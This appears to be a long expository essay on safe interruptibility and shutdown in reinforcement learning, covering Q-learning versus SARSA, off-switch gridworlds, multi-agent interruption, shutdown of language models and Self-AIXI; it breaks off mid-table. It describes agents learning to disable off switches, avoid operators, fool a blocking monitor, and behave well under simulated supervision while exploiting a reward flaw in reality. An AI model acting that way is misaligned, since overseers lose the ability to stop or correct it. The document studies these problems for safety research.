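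Langlois and Everitt found the same trade-off in their experiments. The two algorithms that avoided the whisky also learned to disable an off switch in another of the 2017 gridworlds, while the two that drank it left the switch alone. An algorithm that accounts for changes to its later actions does so whether they come from damage, like the whisky, or from supervision, like the off switch.

Designers can sometimes get both kinds of good behaviour if they can tell damage from supervision in advance. Suppose a drunk agent's policy proposes a move to the right, but the agent staggers left. If Q-learning records the move to the left, it learns nothing about the unreliability of drunk agents. If it records the proposed move to the right, it learns that moves to the right often fail after a drink, just as it would learn that a floor is slippery, and it avoids the whisky. So the designers could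 record the proposed move when the change comes from damage and the actual move when it comes from supervision. This works only when the replacement move depends on nothing about the policy except what it proposes in the present situation, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who inspects the agent's whole program before deciding whether to step in.

Two of Goldman's examples suggest another approach. In one, a radical friend is offered a job that would make the friend conservative. In the other, a small-town student is choosing a university. Both can foresee that their values would change, but only the student already suspects that her current values are wrong, and only she ought to go ahead.

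Everitt and colleagues describe a similarly uncertain agent, which tries to satisfy the user's real wishes without knowing what they are, and treats the user's corrections as evidence. On the grid, it would go to the user as soon as possible if it knew that the corrections were trustworthy. It can plan for future corrections without resisting them, but it may ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative. It might also go too far to get evidence, for instance by forcefully interrogating the user. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest making it TI-ignoring about changes to how it learns from the user, so that the user can still replace that process if it causes trouble.

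## A robot shut down in the rain: learning while being interrupted

On the grid with rocks and diamonds, the user corrected the agent's goal. More often, operators just stop a machine for a while and let it continue later, but this can also distort what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns the robot a bigger reward. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down quickly and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. This gives it more reason to stay in and sort, which its designers didn't want.

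In the leaflet's example, a completed trip outside is worth 10, sorting boxes for the same time is worth 6, and a trip that ends in a shutdown is worth 0. If half the trips end in a shutdown, going outside is worth 5 on average, so a robot that learns from what actually happens will stay in and sort boxes.

If people would always rescue the robot from the rain, it would earn more reward by staying inside. But Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward describes the task correctly and that the rescues are not part of the task. They want the robot to learn what it would have learned if nobody had stepped in. Their more serious worry is that an agent that loses reward whenever someone presses its red button may learn to disable the button.

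### An interruption as a change of policy

In 2015 Armstrong suggested giving an agent a "compensatory reward" to cancel the bias that an interruption would cause. The 2016 paper leaves the rewards alone and changes the agent's behaviour instead. During an interruption, a different policy chooses the agent's actions, such as making the robot stand still or step back from a cliff. The learning algorithm treats these actions as if the robot itself had chosen them.

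This matters because the robot learns from its records. If they show that it tried to carry a box and ended up indoors with nothing, it will learn that carrying boxes often fails. If they instead show that it stood still and got nothing, it will learn only that standing still earns nothing, which is true and harmless.

An *interruption scheme* has three parts:

- The *initiation function*, I, gives a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the present situation calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when the operator has sent a stop signal and 0 otherwise.
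- The *interruption policy*, π^INT, chooses the actions during an interruption.
- The sequence θ_t sets an upper limit, at each step t, on the probability that an interruption takes effect.

If h is everything that has happened so far and π is the agent's own policy (its *base policy*), the agent takes action a with probability

θ_t I(h) π^INT(a|h) + [1 − θ_t I(h)] π(a|h).

With θ_t at 0.9, a stop signal works nine times in ten. A button that always worked could prevent the agent from learning the task. If someone shut the robot down every time it went outside, it would never find out what carrying a box is worth. The scheme therefore lets some interruptions fail early on and requires θ_t to rise toward 1.

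An agent is *safely interruptible* if repeated interruptions do not, in the long run, change what it comes to regard as best. More exactly, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, there must be some sequence θ_t rising to 1 for which the agent's base policy, though it learns from an interrupted history, ends up doing as well as the best policy would if no more interruptions came. At each step, the comparison starts from the agent's actual situation. The strong version of the definition requires the gap between the two policies to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap over time, which leaves room for occasional exploration.

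A safely interruptible robot has to plan as if no one will ever interrupt it again, even though people keep doing so. Designers want this error because a correct forecast would give the robot a reason to avoid the interruptions. Neither actualists nor possibilists would recommend planning this way. An actualist would count being carried inside as a reason against going out. So would a possibilist such as Michael Zimmerman, because the robot doesn't control whether someone carries it in.

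### Two states and a discount of one half

Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to show that the policy with the highest reward under interruptions is not safely interruptible. In the first of two states, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps the agent there. In the second state, a gives 1 again, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

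Without interruptions, always taking a earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Always taking b in the first state is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Now suppose interruptions in the second state take effect with probability θ. The agent still earns 1 for its first action, but it earns 1 for the next one only with probability 1 − θ. Even if nothing went wrong after that, the later steps would add at most 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. Taking a is therefore worth at most

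1 + 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − 0.5θ.

| What the agent does in the first state | No interruptions | Interruptions take effect at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a | 2 | At most 1.75 |
| Always takes b | 1.8 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the reward it actually gets will take b and never enter the second state. Nobody will ever interrupt it, but its policy will always be worth 0.2 less than the best policy for a world without interruptions, so it fails even the weak version of the test. Making interruptions rare would only postpone the failure, because the upper limit on the value of a falls below 1.8 once θ exceeds 0.4, and the definition requires θ to approach 1.

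Making an agent safely interruptible lowers its reward. If it keeps taking *a*, it earns at least 0.05 less than it could when θ is 0.5, and at least 0.3 less when θ is close to 1. The designers accept this loss so that the agent has no reason to avoid the place where they can stop it.

### Why Q-learning passes and SARSA fails

Suppose Q-learning and SARSA have both learned the correct values for a world without interruptions. Each state is then worth 2. The agent takes action a in the first state, earns 1 and arrives in the second, where an interruption forces it to take action b.

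SARSA updates its estimate with the next action the agent actually takes. When an interruption takes effect, that action is b, which earns 0 and leaves the agent in a state worth 2 a step later, so its value is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The target for a in the first state is then 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If interruptions take effect half the time, the targets for a average 1.75. Taking b in the first state is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent learns to prefer b.

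Q-learning computes its target from the best available next action, a, even when the agent is forced to do something else, so the target remains 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Interruptions affect which experiences the agent has, but not how it updates its estimates from each one. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense as long as it keeps trying every action in every state and its exploration fades over time.

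They also showed that SARSA needs only one change. The repaired algorithm, *Safe Sarsa*, draws the next action for its update from its own policy instead of using the one the interruption imposed.

In the example, the base policy would nearly always choose action a, so the target returns to about 2. Like ordinary SARSA, Safe Sarsa takes its own exploration into account, but unlike ordinary SARSA, it ignores the operator's interruptions. As exploration fades, it reaches the same values as Q-learning.

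Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if the cliff were a zone where an operator interrupts the learner, SARSA would avoid being interrupted and Q-learning would not. Each algorithm updates the same way in both cases. SARSA's caution seems sensible beside a cliff, but designers don't want a learner to avoid its operator.

### How often the button may fail

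To learn what an action is worth, the agent has to carry it out uninterrupted many times. In the worst case, an operator presses the button at every step. The agent then takes a random action of its own only if it explores *and* the interruption fails. If exploration or failed interruptions become rare too quickly, the agent might try some action only a few times.

One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules sets the exploration rate to c/√n on the nth visit to a state and the probability of a failed interruption to c′/√n, where c and c′ are positive constants no greater than 1. The product of the two shrinks like 1/n, just slowly enough to guarantee that the agent never stops exploring. If both constants are 1, the button is certain to fail on the first visit, but on the 10,000th visit the agent explores 1% of the time and the button fails 1% of the time.

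Their other schedule depends on the total number of steps, t, and uses c/log t and c′/log t. With both constants at 1, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable from the start but gives the agent fewer chances to learn what happens when nobody stops it. Because the button fails by design, it is hard to recommend for a dangerous machine. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

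Riedl and Harrison's *Enter the Matrix* (2017) criticizes the method for depending on a slow enough schedule, and proposes deceiving the agent instead. When someone presses the button, the agent's inputs switch to a simulation in which it seems to keep working and collecting rewards, so it doesn't notice any loss from the interruption. This removes the need for the schedule, but only while the agent can't tell the simulation from reality.

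A simpler idea is to delete every trip that includes an interruption. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which this misleads the learner. Suppose the warehouse has two doors, and trips succeed one time in three through the north door and half the time through the south door. If the operator interrupts every failing trip through the north door and the designers delete those trips, the records will contain only successes for that door, and the robot will prefer it even though it is worse. In the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement of the 2016 paper, Armstrong also warned that deleting histories changes an agent's behaviour in unfortunate ways.

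### An agent for every computable world

The results for Q-learning and SARSA apply to tasks with a finite number of states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. They don't cover a robot that can drive into a river and be unable to get out. Orseau and Armstrong therefore also asked whether a far more general agent could be safely interruptible.

Orseau and Armstrong adapted an agent by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that can learn to act well in any *deterministic* computable world, one where the same actions always have the same results. This agent keeps a list of possible worlds and acts in the best way for the first one that fits everything it has seen. From time to time it acts at random for a while, in case the true world is further down the list. The obvious candidate had been AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every computable world it might be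 in and which no computer could run. Orseau and Armstrong didn't use it because it doesn't explore enough to guarantee that it will eventually act well in the sense the definition requires.

In the original version, these random spells start with probability 1/t at step t and last for log t steps. They are so rare that θ could rise only as fast as 1 − 1/log(log t), and the button would still fail about 38% of the time after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong made the spells more frequent, with a starting probability that shrinks like 1/√t, so θ can rise faster, as 1 − 1/log t. They proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

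They offer this as a counterexample to the idea, which they trace to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down because it would lose reward. The theorem shows that an agent can learn to act well in an enormous range of worlds without learning to resist its operator, but it is less reassuring about what the agent would do along the way. After a million steps, each random spell lasts about 14 steps, which is long enough to do permanent damage. The definition also compares policies from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that has wrecked its surroundings can still meet it by making the best of what is left.

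### Stops that the agent should plan for

All of these guarantees concern the long run, so they allow an agent to avoid its operator for any finite number of steps, as long as the tendency eventually disappears. They also don't cover agents that already have a bad goal, since Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward is right for the task.

The theorems also don't give the agent any reason to keep its button working. A safely interruptible agent neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, so if its shortest route crossed a switch that disabled the button, it would step on the switch. It would behave like the agent that ignored changes to its goal on the grid with rocks and diamonds.

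A scheduled stop causes a different problem. Orseau and Armstrong imagine an agent that people interrupt for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. It shouldn't resist, but it should prepare, for instance by not leaving a job half done. A Q-learner that has learned to ignore interruptions has no reason to prepare. At 1:55 it would start a ten-minute errand because it values the errand as if nothing would interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

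Åslund and colleagues question the assumption that operators can interrupt an agent everywhere. In their example, the operator can stop the agent in a safe state but not in a dangerous one, and an attacker makes the dangerous state look like the safe one. If the agent has stopped exploring, it will keep taking the action that is best in the safe state and stay trapped in the dangerous one, where nobody can stop it. Some permanent randomness would give it a chance of escaping, but would also make it sometimes take an inferior action everywhere else. Designers therefore have to trade the strict guarantee against resilience to such attacks. They can limit the danger from random actions by restricting which ones the agent may take, for example by ruling out driving off a cliff.

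### Tests with an off switch and a moving cart

Leike and colleagues included a version of the problem in the same set of gridworlds as the whisky. An agent has to pass through a narrow corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point per step, and a trip lasts at most 100 steps. On one square of the corridor, an interruption has a 50% chance of holding the agent there for the rest of the trip. The agent can disable the interruptions by making a detour to a button.

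An interrupted trip scores −100, and a successful one scores somewhat less than 50. An agent that ignores the button therefore averages less than −25, while one that presses it reaches the goal every time and loses only the points deducted for the extra moves. The designers still want the agent not to press the button. They measure this with a hidden score that counts the reward only from trips without an interruption, where the detour wastes moves.

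The on-policy learner A2C learned to press the button, and the off-policy learner Rainbow did not. Rainbow passed only after a small change to the program made it record the move that was carried out instead of the move it chose. For example, when an interruption replaced a move left with a move up, which left the agent in place, Rainbow had to record the move up. Recording the chosen move would have made the button look useful, just as it would have made the whisky look harmful. A2C and Rainbow differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the off-policy update made the difference. Langlois and Everitt's later tests with closely related algorithms are better evidence for that.

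Richard Möhn tried a less artificial task in 2017. A learner pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it, and an interruption ends the attempt whenever the cart moves more than 1 unit to the right of the centre. Möhn compared Q-learning with SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that also updates the estimates for earlier steps. Each learner trained for 156 rounds of 200 attempts each.

Möhn first reported in *Outdated* that interruptions clearly affected both learners. SARSA(λ) spent four to six times as many steps on the left when interruptions were possible, and Q-learning two to three times as many. But the results varied a good deal between runs, and in some the interruptions seemed to push the cart to the right.

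Armstrong then found an error in the counting, which Möhn explained on LessWrong under the name rmoehn. Steps beyond the 1-unit mark never counted. A learner without interruptions could cross the mark, come back and have its later steps counted, while an interrupted learner's attempt ended when it crossed. The two could therefore get different scores even if they behaved the same way up to the crossing.

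Möhn withdrew the conclusions and published a second report, using ten times as much data and stopping the count at the first crossing in both cases.

| Learner | Average position without interruptions | Average position with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA(λ) | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Q-learning | −0.07 | −0.16 |

Negative numbers are positions left of the centre. Both averages moved left, and Q-learning's moved slightly more, the opposite of what one might expect from the theorem. But the shifts are small compared with the spread of positions (a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5), and Möhn ended up with "more questions than answers".

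Even a clear result would not have tested the theorem. Möhn's interruptions ended the attempt, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's temporarily switch the policy and then let the agent continue. After an interruption like Möhn's, Q-learning has no next action to value, so it learns that crossing the mark brings no further reward. Möhn's learners also kept a fixed exploration rate and estimated values with a formula instead of a table. Möhn suggested using the 2016 scheme in a later experiment.

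### Two cars on a narrow road

An agent can also learn from interruptions of other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn rewards for going fast and get a small penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him.

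Bob's car can therefore get more reward by following too closely. Adam's brakes still work, and nobody has tampered with the off switch, but he is now afraid to brake. If he needs to slow down because of snow, he can't do so safely. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent would not solve the problem, because Bob never interrupted his own car.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition is hard to apply when several agents are learning at once. It compares an agent with the best policy, but the best policy for each agent depends on what the others do, and their behaviour may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look at single updates. Their *dynamic safe interruptibility* requires that the agents keep exploring and that, given the situation and what an agent did in it, the probability of each possible update doesn't depend on how likely interruptions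 are.

Q-learners meet this requirement if each observes what all the others do and keeps a separate value for every combination of actions. Bob's car would then learn what happens when it drives close and Adam brakes, and what happens when it drives close and he doesn't. The number of combinations is a problem, though, because ten agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰, or more than a million, in every state.

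Learners that keep values only for their own actions need far less memory, but they fail the test. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if their choices match. The second agent currently prefers 1 and explores 10% of the time, so it picks 0 on 5% of turns. The first agent is therefore rewarded 5% of the time when it plays 0. If interruptions force the second agent to play 1 nine times in ten, that figure falls to 0.5%. The first agent can't detect the cause, so it lowers its estimate of the value of playing 0.

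El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signaling every agent whenever an interruption affects any of them, and having them all discard that step. This works, unlike deleting the robot's interrupted trips, because an interruption here changes which action an agent takes but not what follows from a given combination of actions. Discarding the interrupted steps therefore doesn't selectively remove the bad outcomes.

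The guarantee still has gaps. Interruptions may put the agents in some situations more often than others, which can push them toward one stable pattern of behaviour when several are possible. El Mhamdi and colleagues also left neural networks for later work, and noted that a network might overfit to the situations that interruptions repeatedly put it in.

### When something overrides the chosen action

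In the results for Q-learning and SARSA, the operator decides whether to interrupt based only on the agent's situation. A supervisor might instead inspect the agent's program, or test it in a simulation, before deciding whether to let it act. In Langlois and Everitt's model, whether an action is replaced can depend on the agent's whole policy.

They distinguish two ways an agent can work against its supervisor. It can get into situations where the supervisor is less likely to override it, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. It can also shape its own policy so that the supervisor sees nothing to object to.

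| Algorithm | What it learns to maximize | Avoids places where something overrides it? | Shapes its policy to escape being overridden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reward as if every chosen action went ahead | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reward as if every chosen action went ahead | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Reward from the present action followed by the actions that really come after it | Yes | No |
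| Evolution strategies | Total reward that the whole policy really earns | Yes | Yes |

Virtual Sarsa is the variant from the whisky test that makes the same correction as Safe Sarsa. All the algorithms in the table except Q-learning are on-policy, but they respond in three different ways.

Empirical Sarsa comes closest to actualism. It allows for the possibility that something may replace its later actions, but it compares its present actions as if it could carry out any of them. Evolution strategies will favour a policy that earns more reward because it looks harmless to the supervisor, even though the method has no model of the supervisor.

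Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a task whose reward had an exploitable flaw. The agent chose between working in a simulation and working in reality, and a supervisor stopped it in reality if its policy exploited the flaw when simulated. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw in reality, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa chose to work in the simulation, where nobody would stop it, and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy received the most reward by learning to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality.

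Langlois and Everitt think Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite earning less, because the supervisor can tell from their failures that something is wrong with the reward. This seems right if someone is watching and can fix the reward. If nobody is watching, an agent that ignores supervision keeps trying to do something harmful until an attempt succeeds.

The same kind of problem has appeared outside this small task. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment that William Saunders and colleagues published in 2018, in which a second program learned to block an agent's dangerous actions. The agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the second program.

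Their proofs also depend on endless exploration, which random moves may not provide here. If a supervisor always blocks an action in some state, the agent will never see that action's result, however often it tries. In some tasks, Empirical Sarsa also has nothing to converge to. What it learns affects which of its actions the supervisor replaces, those replacements affect what it learns, and no set of estimates is consistent with both.

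### Shutdown and language models

Orseau and Armstrong's theorems don't cover today's language models. The proof for Q-learning and the convergence proof for SARSA both require a lookup table and a learner that tries every action in every state again and again, but most of the texts a language model has to continue are new to it. Developers also usually train these models by adjusting the policy directly toward whatever earned more reward. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible, and Leike and colleagues say that policy gradient methods, which are of this kind, are not safely interruptible without modification.

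A language model's resistance to shutdown could also have a different source. The robot learns to stay inside because repeated shutdowns lower its estimate of the value of going out. A language model could resist its very first shutdown because it infers from its instructions that it can't finish its task if someone turns it off. Repairing the update rule would not affect that reasoning. A permanent shutdown is also not an interruption in Orseau and Armstrong's sense, because the agent never resumes.

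Shutdown research in 2025 and 2026 therefore looks at what an agent prefers as well as what it learns from interruptions. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* defines the shutdown problem as the problem of training advanced agents that won't resist shutdown, and describes a proposed solution, the POST-Agents Proposal. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

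If a warehouse robot of this kind were going to be shut down at noon, it would prefer bringing in ten boxes by then to bringing in five. If it were going to be shut down at six, it would prefer twenty boxes to ten. But it would have no preference between bringing in ten boxes with a shutdown at noon and bringing in twenty with a shutdown at six. The aim is to give it no reason to spend effort changing when people shut it down.

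Developers train such an agent by giving it less reward each time it chooses the same trajectory length again. The agent then does best by varying the length at random, and under the proposal, this counts as a sign that it has no preference between lengths. Unlike a Q-learning agent, it doesn't have to ignore the shutdown when it plans. If it knows that it will be turned off at noon, it has a reason to finish carrying its last box by then, because it still prefers to get more done in the time it has. The approach relies on the agent staying neutral in situations that differ from its training, and the proofs about Q-learning don't show that it will.

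## Self-AIXI: choosing by predicting one's own future actions

A safely interruptible robot plans with a wrong forecast of its own later actions. An agent can instead learn to forecast its actions accurately and use that forecast to choose each step. Self-AIXI does this. It is a variant of AIXI, the idealized agent that Orseau and Armstrong set aside because it explores too little.

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a theoretical standard for intelligent behaviour. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each one a weight. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long starts with weight 2^−K, so simpler environments start with more weight, and ten extra bits cut the weight about a thousandfold. After each observation, AIXI raises the weights of the environments that made the observation likely and lowers the others. Its model of the world,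 written ξ, is the weighted average of all their predictions. AIXI then works out the best way to act from now on, according to ξ, and takes the first action.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that keeps AIXI's model of the world but drops most of its planning. Self-AIXI also has a self-model, ζ, a second weighted average that covers policies instead of environments and predicts what the agent itself will do. The agent picks the best present action, assuming that it will afterwards act as ζ predicts.

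### Two values for the same action

Let h be everything that has happened so far, and h′ the same record after the agent takes action a and sees the result. Apart from a scaling factor that keeps values between 0 and 1, AIXI values an action as

Q∗(h,a) = E[r + γ max Q∗(h′,a′)],

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Self-AIXI values it as

Q^ζ(h,a) = E[r + γ Σ ζ(a′|h′) Q^ζ(h′,a′)],

where the sum is over the same actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take them. E is the average over what ξ predicts. These are the two equations from the leaflet example, with the whole history in place of the state. AIXI values a first step as a possibilist would, and Self-AIXI as an actualist would. Self-AIXI also resembles Goldman's step-by-step rule, except that Goldman took the facts about later conduct as given, and Self-AIXI has to learn them.

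It learns them from its own behaviour. After the agent takes action a, each policy π in the self-model gets a new weight:

new weight = old weight × π(a|h) / ζ(a|h).

Suppose the translator's self-model contains two policies with equal weights. One always finishes a leaflet after accepting it, and the other finishes one in ten. The forecast probability of finishing is then 0.55, so accepting is worth 5.5 and declining is worth 6. If the translator nevertheless accepted and finished a leaflet, the weight of the reliable policy would rise to 0.5 × 1/0.55, or about 0.91. The forecast probability for the next leaflet would be about 0.92, and accepting it would be worth about 9.2.

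### What planning costs

An agent that plans ten steps ahead, with four possible actions at each step, has 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) sequences of actions to compare. On the cliff grid, a learner can avoid most of this work because many routes pass through the same square and can share one estimate. AIXI can't share estimates this way because its values depend on the whole history. If each action can also have two results, the tree of possible histories has 8¹⁰ endpoints, more than a billion.

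Self-AIXI can estimate its values by sampling. For each of the four present actions, it draws a result from ξ, then its own next action from ζ, then another result, and so on for ten steps. It does this 1,000 times per action, or 4,000 times in total. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of each estimate is at most 0.016, however many steps the runs cover. AIXI can't estimate its values this way, because it needs the best action at every later step, not a typical one.

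The future still branches, because the world can respond in different ways and because ζ gives probabilities instead of a single next action. Sampling lets the agent avoid visiting every branch, but it can miss rare ones. If one future in 10,000 ends in disaster, 1,000 sampled futures will include no disaster about 90% of the time. In its most general form, Self-AIXI, like AIXI, can't run on any computer, because ξ and ζ are averages over infinitely many programs.

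Practical systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program, use a similar shortcut. MuZero searches ahead and trains a neural network to predict the moves that the search will choose, which makes later searches more effective. AIXI keeps nothing from its search and starts again after each observation. Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five test environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two.

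### Why planning around one's conduct can improve it

If the self-model correctly predicts how the agent would act, the value of acting as predicted is the average of Q^ζ over the actions available now, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each. The highest value is at least as high as this average, so the agent does at least as well if it takes the highest-valued action now and then acts as predicted. The same holds if it chooses this way at every step. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *policy improvement*.

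In the leaflet example, a translator that is free to revise its policy would finish any leaflet it accepted. Once its self-model includes this, accepting becomes the better first step. In a longer task, the policy improves at the last step first, then at each earlier step in turn.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes how this builds up in an agent that searches several steps ahead. If the agent searches five steps ahead and its self-model learns to predict the results, another five-step search using those predictions works like a ten-step search. The self-model can then learn to predict the results of that search too. If the self-model includes a wide enough range of policies, it can also learn that the agent keeps improving, and so predict better actions than any the agent has taken before.

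If the self-model were right about every situation, including those the agent never enters, Self-AIXI's values would equal AIXI's. Planning around what it would do and planning around the best it could do would then recommend the same actions. The two recommendations can't match for Professor Procrastinate, who would freely leave the review unwritten even when writing it was best. Self-AIXI always takes the action it rates highest, so if nothing interferes with its actions, it can fall short of AIXI only by being wrong about itself.

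### An agent on its own list

Catt and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI in any environment on its list. More exactly, the expected gap between the best achievable value and Self-AIXI's value, both calculated using ξ, shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the self-model includes Self-AIXI's own policy, because an agent can't learn to predict itself if it has ruled out its actual policy from the start.

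Self-AIXI's own policy is hard to include on the list, because Self-AIXI uses ζ to choose its actions and ζ depends on every policy on the list. Adding Self-AIXI's policy changes ζ, which may change what Self-AIXI does, so that the added policy is no longer the one it follows. Catt and colleagues didn't construct a list that avoids this problem.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct one with a *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Suppose a program consults the oracle on whether it is more likely to output A or B, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. Any fixed answer would be false. The oracle therefore picks A or B at random with equal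 odds, which makes the program equally likely to output either, so neither answer is wrong. Similarly, the man who always does the opposite of a prediction can prove a definite forecast wrong, but not a forecast of 50%.

Wyeth and colleagues proved that if the list contains every policy a program with access to such an oracle could follow, it also contains a version of Self-AIXI, which may have to choose at random between actions it values equally. An ordinary program can approximate some reflective oracles better and better, though nobody can tell how close it is at any point. Wyeth and colleagues also suggest that Self-AIXI may describe human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

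### Sink or swim

The theorem also relies on a condition that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". They first prove that the self-model becomes accurate along the histories the agent actually produces, so that choosing the best present action eventually gains almost nothing over the predicted behaviour. To conclude that the agent's whole policy is nearly the best possible, they also need to limit the shortfall from ideal value after other actions the agent might have taken. The condition requires this shortfall to be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the actions the agent does take, or about 1.11 times if γ is 0.9. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic cases.

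The translator with the 0.55 forecast doesn't meet this condition. Declining leaves no shortfall, but accepting does, because its ideal value is 10 and its forecast value is 5.5. The translator therefore declines. If both policies in its self-model accept new leaflets equally often, declining gives it no evidence about which policy it follows, so it will decline every leaflet it is offered, although it would finish any it accepted. Its predictions about its actual behavior can still be perfectly accurate, because its mistake is about what it would do after accepting a leaflet, and it never accepts one.

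Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, makes the objection with the example of an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink, and drowning is much worse than staying put. The best plan is to jump in and swim. But an agent that isn't sure it would swim may never jump, and so never find out. According to Wyeth, the condition covertly gives the agent the knowledge that it would swim, and thus "essentially assumes the conclusion". I think this is right. The theorem was meant to show that the agent would learn to rely on itself, and the condition leaves out the cases where it doesn't.

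AIXI can get stuck in a similar way if it suspects that the *world* contains a trap, but it would jump off the island, because it plans as if it controlled all its later actions. This assumption can also lead to bad choices. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent with a self-model can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out, as SARSA learned to avoid the whisky.

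Wyeth also tried to prove a replacement theorem, which would show that an agent does nearly as well as possible if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing the same way. A later note on the post says the proof is broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

### Repairing the proof with exploration

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, make Self-AIXI sometimes take a random action. The translator then occasionally accepts a leaflet by chance and finishes it. After one such success, its forecast rises from 0.55 to 0.92, and it accepts the next leaflet on purpose.

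The general proof works for a similar reason. With four actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, every action has at least a 0.025 chance at each step, and any three particular actions in a row have at least one chance in 64,000. Since the agent might take any short detour at any time, its overall predictions can't become accurate while its forecasts for such detours stay badly wrong. Long detours matter less because of the discount: with γ at 0.9, rewards more than 22 steps ahead make up less than a tenth of the total value. Kim and Lee use these facts to show that the agent eventually gets within a chosen distance of the best possible value, without the "sensible off-policy" condition. The proof still requires the agent's own policy to be on its list, which reflective oracles make possible.

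The agent never quite reaches the best value because it never stops exploring. In the proof, exploration can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the exploration rate. With γ at 0.9, exploring once in a thousand steps could lose up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee may also take a very long time to apply, because at an exploration rate of 0.1 the guaranteed minimum chance of taking one particular 22-step detour is about 10^−35.

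Exploration doesn't make the swim safe, either. An agent that jumps in at random may also make a random move that sinks it, and this wouldn't count as a failure under the theorem or Orseau and Armstrong's definition. Catt and colleagues mention this danger in explaining that they didn't aim for certain stronger kinds of long-run optimality because agents that achieve those are certain to die eventually.

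Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI, predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each action, based on what followed similar actions in the past, and explores at a fixed rate. It has no model of the world and no separate self-model. Kim and Lee prove the same kind of guarantee for it. But if its records come from another agent's behaviour, AIQI learns how well actions turned out when that agent chose the later actions. It may then choose badly, even though AIXI could have learned to act as well as possible from the same records.

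### One's own action as evidence

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and is not part of it. Self-AIXI models itself, but it keeps that model separate from its model of the world. Its actions change only the weights of policies, and its observations change only the weights of environments.

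Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Their *embedded* agents assign weights to whole universes, each of which includes the agent's behaviour and everything else. An action changes these weights, so it can also be evidence about other things in the universe.

Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma once against an opponent that may run the same program. Each player cooperates or defects without first seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are those Meulemans and colleagues use, and the beliefs are made up for illustration.

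| Agent | Opponent | Agent's belief beforehand | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.4 | 2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0.1 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0.1 | 3 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.4 | 1 |

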